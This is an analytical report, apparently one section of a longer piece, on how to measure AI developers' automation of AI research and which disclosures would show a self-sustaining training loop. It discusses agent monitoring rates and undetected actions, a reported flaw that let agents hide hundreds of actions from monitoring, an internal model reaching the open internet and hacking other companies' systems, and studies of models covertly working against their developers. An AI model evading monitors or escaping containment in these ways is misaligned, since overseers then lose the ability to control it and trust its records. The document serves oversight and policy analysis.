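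The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is hard to judge from written records. For example, an engineer might ask Claude to build a filter for training data, leaving a log that contains her request, a long series of actions by Claude and her reply, "Looks good". The task belongs at level 3 if she had already worked out the design and checked every part of the result, but at level 4 if she asked for something that worked and glanced at the outcome. The log may be nearly identical in both cases. Agents also write part of the record themselves, and in Epoch AI's InnovationEval, the agents' reports made their own contributions hard to assess.

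A simple test would be to have the staff who did the work rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. With 200 tasks and an agreement rate near 90%, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. The direction of the disagreements would matter as much as their number, since staff may have reasons to overstate or understate their part.

METR's assessment that autumn offers some outside evidence on the overall level of automation. The Indian Express reports that METR found human researchers still in control at Anthropic, with much of the acceleration coming from their use of AI as a research assistant. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Both findings are consistent with an index that has most work at level 3 and none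 at level 5, but they are too general to show whether the level-4 share should have been 15%, 26% or 35%.

METR also saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, so the level 5 figure may not stay at zero. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators in the company, who could provide a more direct check. McCandlish described that arrangement as separate from METR's assessment.

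### The figures on agents and computing power

The rest of Anthropic's post covers how closely the agents are monitored and how the company uses its chips. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total.

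A second system examines what the agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. About 50 of the most serious go to human reviewers. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per 1,000 are flagged, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People therefore look at about one transcript in every one to two million through this channel.

Engineers presumably also read some of their own agents' work, so this isn't all of the human oversight. But it gives an idea of how supervision works when AI leads a task. A person may approve the finished product while automated systems monitor nearly every step.

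The low rate of blocked actions is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the agents rarely try anything dangerous or that the monitor misses a lot. If every block was justified, the same number of blocks would fit with about 2,400 dangerous actions getting through among the decisions analysed if the monitor catches 90% of them, or about 190,000 if it catches 10%.

Anthropic measured how it used its computing power from 13 to 20 July. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research. Business Today notes that Anthropic considers both estimates conservative. The company cautions that safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing as much computing power as training a frontier model, so the percentages are a poor guide to its overall effort on safety.

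The two safety percentages also put a rough limit on how much computing power AI-driven research used. Call its share of the total *d*. Safety work within AI-driven research then used 12% of *d*, and this can't be more than the 6% that all safety work used:

0.12 × *d* ≤ 0.06, so *d* ≤ 0.5.

If the two figures define safety work in the same way, AI-driven research used at most about half of the research computing power that week. Yet by August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. The periods differ slightly, and a level-3 task may not count as "AI-driven". Still, the contrast suggests that the same company could score very differently depending on whether the score is based on tasks or computing power.

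### Two companies with the same average

Some problems with organisation scores would remain even if every rating were correct. Suppose two companies each divide their research into ten tasks of equal size. The first has all ten tasks at level 4, while the second has eight at level 5 and two at level 0. Both companies average 4.0, so the average doesn't distinguish them.

The first company has AI doing most of every task under supervision. At the second, people do two tasks entirely by themselves and almost none of the work on the other eight. If each task would take people 100 hours without AI, and supervising a level-4 task takes 10 hours, the first company needs 100 hours of human work for all ten tasks. The second has the same average but needs 200 hours, assuming that its level-5 tasks take no human time.

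Whether the first company is closer to doing without people depends on what the second company's two remaining tasks are. AI could probably take over formatting reports and updating a database soon, but if the tasks are choosing what to train next and judging whether a gain is real, the company may depend on its researchers for years. The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic that would prevent further progress in capabilities. An average could not have established this, because it doesn't show which tasks lag behind or whether the rest of the work has to wait for them.

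An average also treats every step on the scale as equally large, although the levels only rank degrees of automation. Going from 0 to 1 means people occasionally use AI to look something up, while going from 4 to 5 means they largely stop supervising.

Anthropic avoids these problems by publishing shares of work instead of an average. Its August ratings would average between 3.0 and 3.3, which would hide that AI was leading a quarter of the work. But shares can also hide the important cases. Less than 10% of Anthropic's research was below level 3, and the size of that part matters less than whether it consists of chores or the company's main decisions.

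### How the weights change the result

Turning ratings into a share of "work" requires deciding how much each task counts. Suppose engineering makes up 60% of a company's work records but uses 25% of its computing power. Suppose also that, by either measure, half of the engineering is at level 4, compared with a tenth of everything else. Then 34% of the company's work is at level 4 if tasks are weighted by records, but 20% if they are weighted by computing power.

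| What determines the weight | Contribution of engineering | Contribution of other work | Total at level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of work records | 60% × 50% = 30% | 40% × 10% = 4% | 34% |
| Computing power | 25% × 50% = 12.5% | 75% × 10% = 7.5% | 20% |

Both rows describe the same company. The first might be more useful for studying how AI affects its staff, and the second for studying who controls its chips. Weighting by working hours would give a third result. All three would probably give too little weight to high-level planning, which Owen found matters far more than you would expect from the time spent on it.

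The weights can also change over time. If agents begin to log their work in more detail, engineering might grow from 60% to 80% of the records. The level-4 share would then rise from 34% to 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%), even if AI had taken on no new work.

If each type of task counts once, the score depends on how finely someone has divided the list. Suppose three of ten tasks are at level 4, which gives a share of 30%. Splitting one of those three into five smaller tasks, all at level 4, makes it seven of fourteen, or 50%. Anthropic's result covers 378 specific types, so a single split would hardly affect it, but systematically dividing engineering more finely than planning would change it.

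IT之家 and TecnoAndroid describe the sampling and rating in Anthropic's method, but not the weighting. The share that Claude leads may therefore be a share of recorded tasks, of task types or of something else, and these shares could differ as much as the two rows in the table.

### When outsiders have to fill the gaps

Anthropic could at least read its own records, but outsiders scoring a company that publishes no index would have to rely on technical reports, blog posts, interviews and job advertisements. Suppose they list 60 tasks, the documents are clear enough to rate 24 of them, and 12 of those are at level 4.

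The true share of tasks at level 4 is between 20% (12/60, if none of the other 36 tasks is at that level) and 80% (48/60, if all of them are), and the documents can't narrow this range. Using the midpoint, 50%, as the score would mean assuming that the company's undisclosed work resembles the work it talks about, though readers could mistake the score for a finding. That assumption is doubtful, because companies like to describe their most impressive uses of AI and may also keep quiet about the ones that give them the greatest advantage over competitors.

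A cautious evaluator might count a task as automated only if its automation is documented. This company would then score 20%. If a second company were no more automated but published more, so that the evaluator could rate 54 of its 60 tasks and found 27 at level 4, it would score 45%. Half of the tasks at each company could be at level 4, and the second would score far higher only because it published more.

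The same rule makes sense when the evaluator wants to measure openness. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched in 2023, scores AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, such as the sources of their training data or the computing power they used. A developer earns a point for disclosing the information, whatever it turns out to be, and deserves none if it discloses nothing, because the index is meant to penalise withholding information.

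That index also shows how quickly disclosure can change a score. The average in the first edition was 37 out of 100. For the second, in 2024, the researchers asked developers to send them reports, which included facts the companies had not published before, and the average rose to 58. The group of companies had changed somewhat, but much of the increase came from developers disclosing more about existing models and practices. In an automation ranking based on public documents, a similar increase in disclosure could be mistaken for a large increase in automation.

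Such a ranking would also give companies a reason to change what they publish. If regulators responded to high scores with stricter rules, companies could most easily lower their scores by publishing less. If investors took high scores as a sign of technical leadership, companies would have reason to describe useful scripts as autonomous researchers. Evaluators can limit these problems by publishing each company's full range, 20% to 80% for the first and 45% to 55% for the second. These ranges overlap, so the evidence doesn't show which company is more automated.

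### Ranking companies that publish their own figures

Developers would still be hard to rank if they all released an index. Business Today reports that Anthropic thinks other AI companies could regularly publish comparable measurements, but the numbers available now measure different things. By October, OpenAI's agents were finishing without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that staff chose to delegate. At another company, AI leads 26% of all the research that the company measured. The higher figure doesn't make OpenAI more automated, because it is a success rate on delegated tasks rather than a share of all measured research.

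A common method would remove that problem, but scores would still depend on the mix of work each company does. Two developers could automate each kind of task to the same degree, with half of engineering work and a tenth of all other work at level 4, and still score differently. One that spends 70% of its effort on engineering would score 38%, while one that spends 30% on it would score 22%.

Statisticians face a similar problem when they compare death rates between a country with many old people and one with many young people. They calculate what each country's rate would be if both had the same mix of ages. Evaluators could likewise apply one standard mix of tasks to every AI company, and the two developers would then score the same. They would need each company's results for each kind of task and would have to agree on the mix, which again requires choosing weights.

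Adjusted scores would also measure something different. If AI leads more of the first developer's work, that may matter for its costs and risks, even if the only reason is that the developer does more engineering. A regulator might want the unadjusted score, while a researcher comparing how good the companies are at automation might want the adjusted one.

### Scales that grade the training method

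All of these scores use a scale that rates tasks by how people and AI share the work. A 2026 survey instead grades training methods by how much outside data they need. Methods at one end of such a scale train a model on material that people or other models have produced, while methods at the other end have the model generate its own practice material and learn from the results.

A method can rank high on one scale and low on the other. DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without records of human games. It needed almost no outside data beyond the rules, but people designed and ran the training. iCoder-27B is nearly the opposite case, because an AI agent carried out most of its post-training but it learned partly from a stronger model.

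The outside-data scale helps show whether a loop could run out of material, which automation levels don't measure. A company might have AI at level 5 in every task and still depend on a supply of new human writing or on another developer's model. Its progress could stall if that supply ran short. A method that needs no outside data can also stall if the practice tasks it generates stop being useful.

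This scale is less suited to scoring an organisation, because a developer may train one model on web text in pre-training, a stronger model's answers in the next stage and its own attempts in reinforcement learning. Averaging the three would create the same problem as averaging task levels. A top grade on both scales also wouldn't establish a closed loop, since neither covers takeover.

### What a trend can show

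An organisation score is most useful for comparing a company with itself over time. A method that rates every task slightly too high will do so each time, so much of the error cancels out. Suppose Anthropic's index always overstates the level-4 share by 30%. The true share would then have risen from below 1% in February to 20% in August, rather than the reported 26%, which would still be a very large increase in Claude's role.

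Epoch AI drew up its list partly so that researchers could extrapolate new trends, such as the fraction of tasks that AI has automated or how much AI helps researchers with each one. Envisioning describes another purpose, which is to help people interpret benchmark results. If a benchmark score jumps but none of the related tasks moves up a level over the following year, the benchmark probably left out something that matters in practice.

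Anthropic's figures for February and August are not enough on their own for a forecast, because several plausible curves fit them. If the February figure was exactly 1%, a straight line reaches 90% at level 4 about 15 months after August. Growth by a constant percentage each month gets there in a little over two months, and an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, takes about five and a half. More frequent measurements would help to tell these curves apart, but the remaining tasks may be harder to automate than the first quarter, and no curve based on the earlier tasks can account for that.

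The trend in automation also doesn't measure how fast the company is progressing. The level-4 share grew more than 26-fold in six months, while METR found that the company's pace of progress had only about doubled. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish in the following weeks its own analysis of its rate of progress. Comparing the two series over several years could show whether jumps in the index tend to precede faster progress, which a single pair of figures can't show.

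The score can change because of policy as well as technology. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if AI companies coordinate to slow down frontier development. If the company required closer human direction of its agents, tasks could fall from level 4 to level 3 even while Claude kept improving. Relaxing a rule could immediately raise the level of tasks. Readers of the index would need to know when the rules changed, just as readers of OpenAI's usage figures need to know when it restricted work on Astra.

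Most importantly, the method has to stay the same, which is difficult because the rater is a product that the company keeps replacing. A newer Claude might detect human contributions that its predecessor missed, or apply a looser standard for what counts as leading a task. METR's time-horizon estimates for existing models also shifted when it changed its tasks and testing software. If Anthropic switches to a new rater, it could have both the old and new raters score the July tasks. Any difference would come from the rater, so Anthropic could subtract it before reporting how much the work had changed.

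## What would have to be disclosed to establish a closed loop

To show whether it has a closed learning loop, a developer would need to publish records of which model built which and of the decisions that people had to make. No automation score, however high, can establish that the loop is closed.

### From the conditions to the records

Each of the five conditions for a closed loop needs its own evidence.

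| Condition | What the developer would record | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Which earlier models wrote the new model's training code, data and rewards | The earlier models improved only a harness |
| Takeover | Which model does this work in the next round | The old model keeps the job |
| No human decision | Who or what made each major decision, how many hours people worked, and when and why they intervened | A person had to choose, approve or repair something |
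| Independent check | Scores from an evaluator that the loop doesn't control | The new model does no better on that evaluator's tests |
| Persistence | The same records for the next round | The next round brings no gain |

The models' ancestry should be the easiest part to document, because a developer's software can record the model behind every change an agent makes. The record has to include other companies' models too. For example, iCoder-27B's training relied on GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a record that named only its Qwen base model would omit both.

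Proving that nobody had to make a decision is much harder. One necessary human decision refutes the claim, but a log that shows none doesn't prove it, because researchers may have made one in an unrecorded conversation. A developer could rule this out with a trial where staff can stop the run but can't change its goal, code, data or settings. If a model trained a successor under those conditions and the successor then took over its role, nobody could have been quietly steering the process. Giving up the ability to correct a frontier model just to prove this would be reckless, so the trial would have to use small models and would leave open whether the loop also runs by itself with frontier models.

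The count of human hours has to start before launch, so that it includes work like the iCoder team's written procedures.

A developer should also disclose how much computing power each round used, since a model may be better only because more computing power went into it. A comparison with human-led work would help too, provided both sides have the same total budget. If an AI-led project spends 2 million chip-hours on running its agents and 8 million on experiments and training, the human-led team should get 10 million for experiments and training, not just 8 million. The comparison would show whether AI has made the research better or has only replaced the staff. It wouldn't show whether the loop is closed, since a loop could run without people and still do worse than they would.

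### A specimen disclosure

In an invented example, a company might disclose a record for its model, Alder-3, and the same record for its successor, Alder-4. The company would list 40 major decisions in advance, including the goal, the choice of data, the launch of the main run and the handover of development to the new model.

| Record | Alder-3 | Alder-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Developing model | Alder-2 | Alder-3 |
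| Developing model's contribution | 96% of changes to the training code, all rewards | 98% of changes to the training code, all rewards |
| Major decisions | 29 by Alder-2 alone, 8 by Alder-2 with human approval, 3 by people (goal, computing budget, handover) | 34 by Alder-3 alone, 5 by Alder-3 with human approval, 1 by people (computing budget) |
| Human work | 5,200 hours | 1,900 hours |
| Unplanned human interventions | 22 | 4, all to correct faulty rewards |
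| Computing power | 20 million chip-hours | 40 million chip-hours |
| Outside evaluator's score, old model and new | 40 and 52 | 52 and 61 |
| Comparison at equal computing cost | Three small trials each: average gain of 6 points with Alder-2 in charge, 5 with people in charge | Not repeated |

A reader could conclude that this is not a closed loop and see why. People still set the computing budget, and they had to step in four times because Alder-3 was training its successor on faulty rewards. But each developing model did change its successor's weights, Alder-3 took over from Alder-2, and an outside evaluator found a gain in both rounds.

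The company could use the same figures to write a very different announcement, saying that Alder-3 wrote 98% of the changes to its successor's training code, that people worked 63% fewer hours than in the previous round, and that the new model scored nine points higher. All of this would be true, but readers who saw only the announcement might well think the loop had closed.

The approvals are harder to interpret. Suppose staff accepted all 13 proposals that needed approval over the two rounds, without changes. The approvals may have been a formality that the company could drop, but 13 acceptances in a row are also statistically compatible with a true rejection rate of up to about 21%. At that rate, if each round had five proposals, people would reject at least one in about two rounds out of three.

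The figures also don't show whether the loop would sustain itself if it closed. The gain fell from 12 points to 9 even though the second round used twice as much computing power, which suggests that the loop wouldn't sustain itself. However, if each score has a margin of error of two points, the three-point difference between the gains has a margin of about five. A reader would need several more rounds to be sure that progress was slowing. The small trials also don't show whether Alder-2 is a better developer than people, because three attempts each are too few to establish a one-point difference.

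### Six measures of automation in practice

No company has published a record like Alder's. Chan and colleagues made the most detailed proposal for regular reporting in March 2026, suggesting fourteen metrics for automated AI research. Apart from staff surveys of productivity, six of them relate most directly to how far a company has automated its work in practice. The last column gives the paper's ratings of how sensitive the information is.

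| Metric | What it can detect | How it can mislead | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI's recommendations replacing human judgement | Staff may understate AI's part | High |
| Researchers' time | A shift from doing research to directing and checking AI | It misses mental effort and thinking away from the screen | Low to moderate |
| Headcount | Fewer researchers doing the same work | Funding and the job market also affect hiring | Moderate to high |
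| Distribution of computing power | More chips running AI agents inside the company | Customer demand and more efficient software also change the shares | High |
| Capital share of spending | Computing power replacing labour | Bigger training runs and dearer chips also raise it | Moderate |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Important actions that need no human consent | Practice may differ from the written rules | Moderate to high |

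The survey of high-stakes decisions comes closest to Alder's decision record. Staff would complete it whenever they approved a large training run, divided computing power between teams or released a model. They would say whether AI had proposed the options, analysed the data, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted without much change. The last answer is the most revealing, because a manager who always adopts the AI's recommendation is only formally in charge. A survey can't show whether the decisions were good, though, and a company that lets AI make bad decisions may not be speeding up at all.

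The permission list would help readers interpret the survey. If the rules require a person to approve every large run, but the survey shows people always adopt the AI's recommendation, the approval may be a formality. If the rules let AI launch runs but it never does, the permission is weak evidence of automation. The list would also take little work to produce, since a company has to set its agents' permissions anyway.

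Chan and colleagues suggest measuring researchers' time with software that uses AI to classify what is on each researcher's screen. The software would distinguish writing code or designing experiments from prompting an AI system and reviewing its output. This is the least commercially sensitive of the six, though employees may object to the surveillance. The software could also count human hours more accurately than researchers could from memory.

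The capital share is the simplest to calculate:

computing costs for research / total research spending.

A company that spends $8 billion on computing power and $2 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 80%. If the price of chips doubles and the company buys just as many, the share rises to $16 billion out of $18 billion, or 89%, without any new automation. Chan and colleagues suggest reading the capital share alongside the distribution of computing power, which would show whether the money went to larger training runs or to AI agents. Comparing agents used inside the company with the service it runs for customers would also help separate automation from ordinary growth.

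Headcount could be badly misleading just when it mattered most, because the people who do the remaining tasks can become more valuable as AI takes over others. A company might therefore keep hiring until shortly before it no longer needed researchers. Chan and colleagues note a similar problem with their metrics in general. Automating a single human activity that limits overall progress could speed up that progress greatly while barely changing the figures. At the invented company, for example, removing the last purely human decision would change one entry in 40.

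None of the fourteen metrics records which model built which, so even a complete set couldn't establish takeover. Chan and colleagues meant them to track automation and its effects on progress and oversight, which is possible even if a company has nothing like a closed loop.

### What policy groups want companies to publish

Toner and colleagues suggest disclosures that would fill some of the gaps in a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University centre that held the 2025 workshop on automated AI research. They would track how often people review AI's work or intervene in it, and the share of improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author. They would also compare the computing power used for experiments designed by AI with that used for experiments designed by people. Finally, they would track the gap between a company's best internal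 model and its best public one, since the internal model may already be building the next model.

The workshop didn't agree on strong policy recommendations. One option in its report is two-tier disclosure, with sensitive details going to the government and more general figures to the public. Another is to protect whistleblowers who report dangerous but legal activities, which could easily include running a closed loop. Most existing protections cover only illegal conduct.

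Participants were divided on whether disclosure should be compulsory. Some who had worked in government thought companies were already fairly willing to share information informally. A strict legal duty could give company lawyers more control over what is released, and could write into law a list of indicators that soon becomes outdated. These are real drawbacks, but the public can't check information that is shared informally, and a company can stop sharing it at any time.

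The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, builds on CSET's list. It wants companies to publish how often people intervene in each type of task, what data they train on, and how much of their progress comes from algorithms, data and other sources. It argues that this would restore an older norm, noting that OpenAI published detailed information about GPT-3's design, training and data in 2020.

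But IFP wants disclosure of this information to remain voluntary. It would have Congress protect whistleblowers and require companies to disclose only how they manage risks, what incidents occur and how they intend their models to behave. This would avoid some of the problems discussed at the CSET workshop, but it would also let companies withhold most of the records that could reveal a closed loop, and companies with something to hide would have the strongest reason to withhold them.

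### Knowing when to stop

Publishing more figures doesn't settle what anyone should do about them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a paper from October 2026, objects that Chan and colleagues' metrics come with no stopping point. For example, AI's share of high-stakes decisions might rise from 30% to 60%, but nobody has said which percentage is too high. The paper makes the same objection to the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish.

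Its alternative is to test whether people still understand the work. Auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a change to a training recipe, and question the people responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. Staff could use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions for them. At least one person would have to be able to explain each important aspect, including the design, the code and the reasons for decisions. Staff would not have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field understands.

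The result would be a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depended on the work, even for internal use, until its staff had made up the deficit. A unit responsible for repeated failures would lose its authority to release anything.

If a share *f* of all the work would fail and auditors choose *n* pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

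1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If *f* is 25%, 17 audits per quarter have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If *f* is 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. A single failure is weak evidence of a widespread problem, because 17 audits would still find at least one 58% of the time at a company where only 5% of the work would fail.

A comprehension audit can't establish whether a loop is closed. Staff might fully understand a successor that an AI system designed and trained by itself, or fail to understand one they built with a lot of AI help. The audit is more useful for checking the human approvals in a decision record, because if nobody can explain what they approved, the AI effectively made the decision.

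It provides a stopping point, but the pass mark is still a matter of judgement, and it measures understanding rather than danger. Some researchers doubt that anyone can find a good threshold. The paper cites a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the risk of an intelligence explosion.

### Secrecy, cost, gaming and definitions

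Some of these records are commercially sensitive, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing power and training details as examples. But a company could disclose much of a decision record without the details that competitors want. An entry could state that Alder-3 changed the training data mixture without approval, but omit the mixture itself. IFP adds that leading companies probably know most of the general science already, and that the public interest in how far each company has automated its research outweighs the commercial harm. It makes an exception for new breakthroughs.

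Companies could give more sensitive records to the government or to an outside reviewer in confidence. This has worked on a small scale. For a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can't check that statement, but they know that an outside reviewer has seen the redacted information. For its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR also received five passages withheld from the public and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

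Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could also collect confidential figures and publish only industry-wide averages. This would protect individual companies, but it would also hide a company that is far more automated than the rest. If four companies of equal size use 10% of their research computing power for AI agents and a fifth uses 90%, the average is 26%, the same as if all five used 26%. Averages are useful for following the industry's progress, but they can't establish that any particular company has a closed loop.

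Cost is a weaker objection for most of the records, because companies already track their research spending for budgets and taxes, and their agents already produce extensive logs. The comparison with human-led work is more expensive. Running it on small models would limit the cost, but the result might not carry over to large ones.

The risk that companies will game the figures is more worrying, because investors and regulators give them opposite reasons to do so, as they would with automation scores. A company could also keep a loop formally open by adding an approval step that nobody takes seriously. A reviewer with access to the original records could check how long people spent on each approval and how often they refused. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire outside organisations to collect the data, which would make distortion harder, although those organisations would still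 be paid by the companies they report on.

Even if a company discloses its logs honestly, they may be incomplete, and it can't prove who made a decision from logs that an agent was able to avoid. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that, during a pilot at OpenAI in July and August, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

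Differing definitions cause confusion even when nobody is trying to mislead. The *Comprehension Audits* paper quotes a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. At the scale's fourth step, "The loop is fully closed and most agents are kicked off by Claude". But people still steer the work and handle exceptions at that step, so it wouldn't count as a closed learning loop here, and it needn't involve training a successor. Cherny puts Anthropic at step three and moving towards four. Someone who took his phrase at face value could easily conclude that Anthropic was about to remove people from model development.

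An outside organisation that used the same definitions at every company would largely solve this problem. It would need much deeper access to some records than evaluators have usually had. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough, partly because some of the most serious risks arise while a company is using the model internally, which is also when a closed loop would run.

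Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside a company try to verify or refute the company's specific safety claims. That method would also suit claims about automation. For example, a company could state that in the past six months no model had started a large training run without a person's approval. Evaluators could then look for a counterexample, which is much easier than measuring how automated the whole company is.

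### What the law requires

Current rules require companies to say something about their internal use of AI, but not to publish records like these. As Chan and colleagues quote it, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a large developer of frontier models to describe how it assesses and manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". That includes the risk of a model getting around the company's oversight. A company can meet this requirement without reporting how much of its research is done by AI.

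New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires a published safety framework that applies to models in internal use. IFP says that neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated AI research, and that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose an incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. SB 53 does protect employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a catastrophic danger, so it could help reveal a dangerous closed loop that the company had no duty to announce.

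Toner and colleagues found in January 2026 that SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both did little to make indicators of research automation public. They also note that the EU's AI Act may not cover a model that a company uses internally outside the EU. According to Chan and colleagues, the Act requires some disclosure of the computing power used for pre-training. That would help fill in one row of Alder's record, but wouldn't show who had made the decisions.

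Bills before the US Congress would go further. According to IFP, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report confidentially to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, is more relevant to a closed loop because it would require a report when an internal model had shown, without prompting, that it could substantially accelerate or automate AI research. This would give the government early warning of the capability, but a model could trigger the report without having trained a successor.

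### Whether companies have kept their pledges

For now, embedded evaluators are the outsiders most likely to see the necessary records. Anthropic pledged in September to give them access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

Anthropic has largely done what it promised, at least with one organisation. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, and the redaction rules resemble those for METR's autumn assessment. Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited rights so far. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on biological and chemical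 weapons, and evaluators at its level of access need Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR's access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share the architecture when the stakes justify doing so. METR could still find out whether a person or Claude had decided to change an architecture, but it might find it hard to judge whether the change was a minor adjustment or the main reason the next model was better.

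OpenAI has gone less far. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that would carry out assessments inside the company. OpenAI gives them access to selected resources, depending on the job, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists model checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with staff among the resources available. The table combines its descriptions of the assignments with details from the assessors.

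| Assessor | Assignment at OpenAI | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | Analysing models during training to find faults and improve alignment | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Two separate assessments |
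| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests after training | Six weeks |

This work is useful, but it isn't the access Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Slack messages, which Anthropic used for its automation index, would be especially important for tracing human decisions.

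OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations and thinks OpenAI may well be meeting its separate commitments under the White House accord on AI safety, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

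The terms of publication have improved since OpenAI's summer pilot. In that pilot, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but they had agreed to publish only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose redactions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work in the new programme, so readers will at least be able to tell whether it found nothing or wasn't allowed to look.

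Apollo's assignment is also relevant to one step in a possible loop, because it includes whether models try to undermine the alignment or control of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a much narrower six-week review, which is probably too short to follow a model from its training to its work on the next one. None of the four organisations is assigned to measure how much of OpenAI's research still depends on people.
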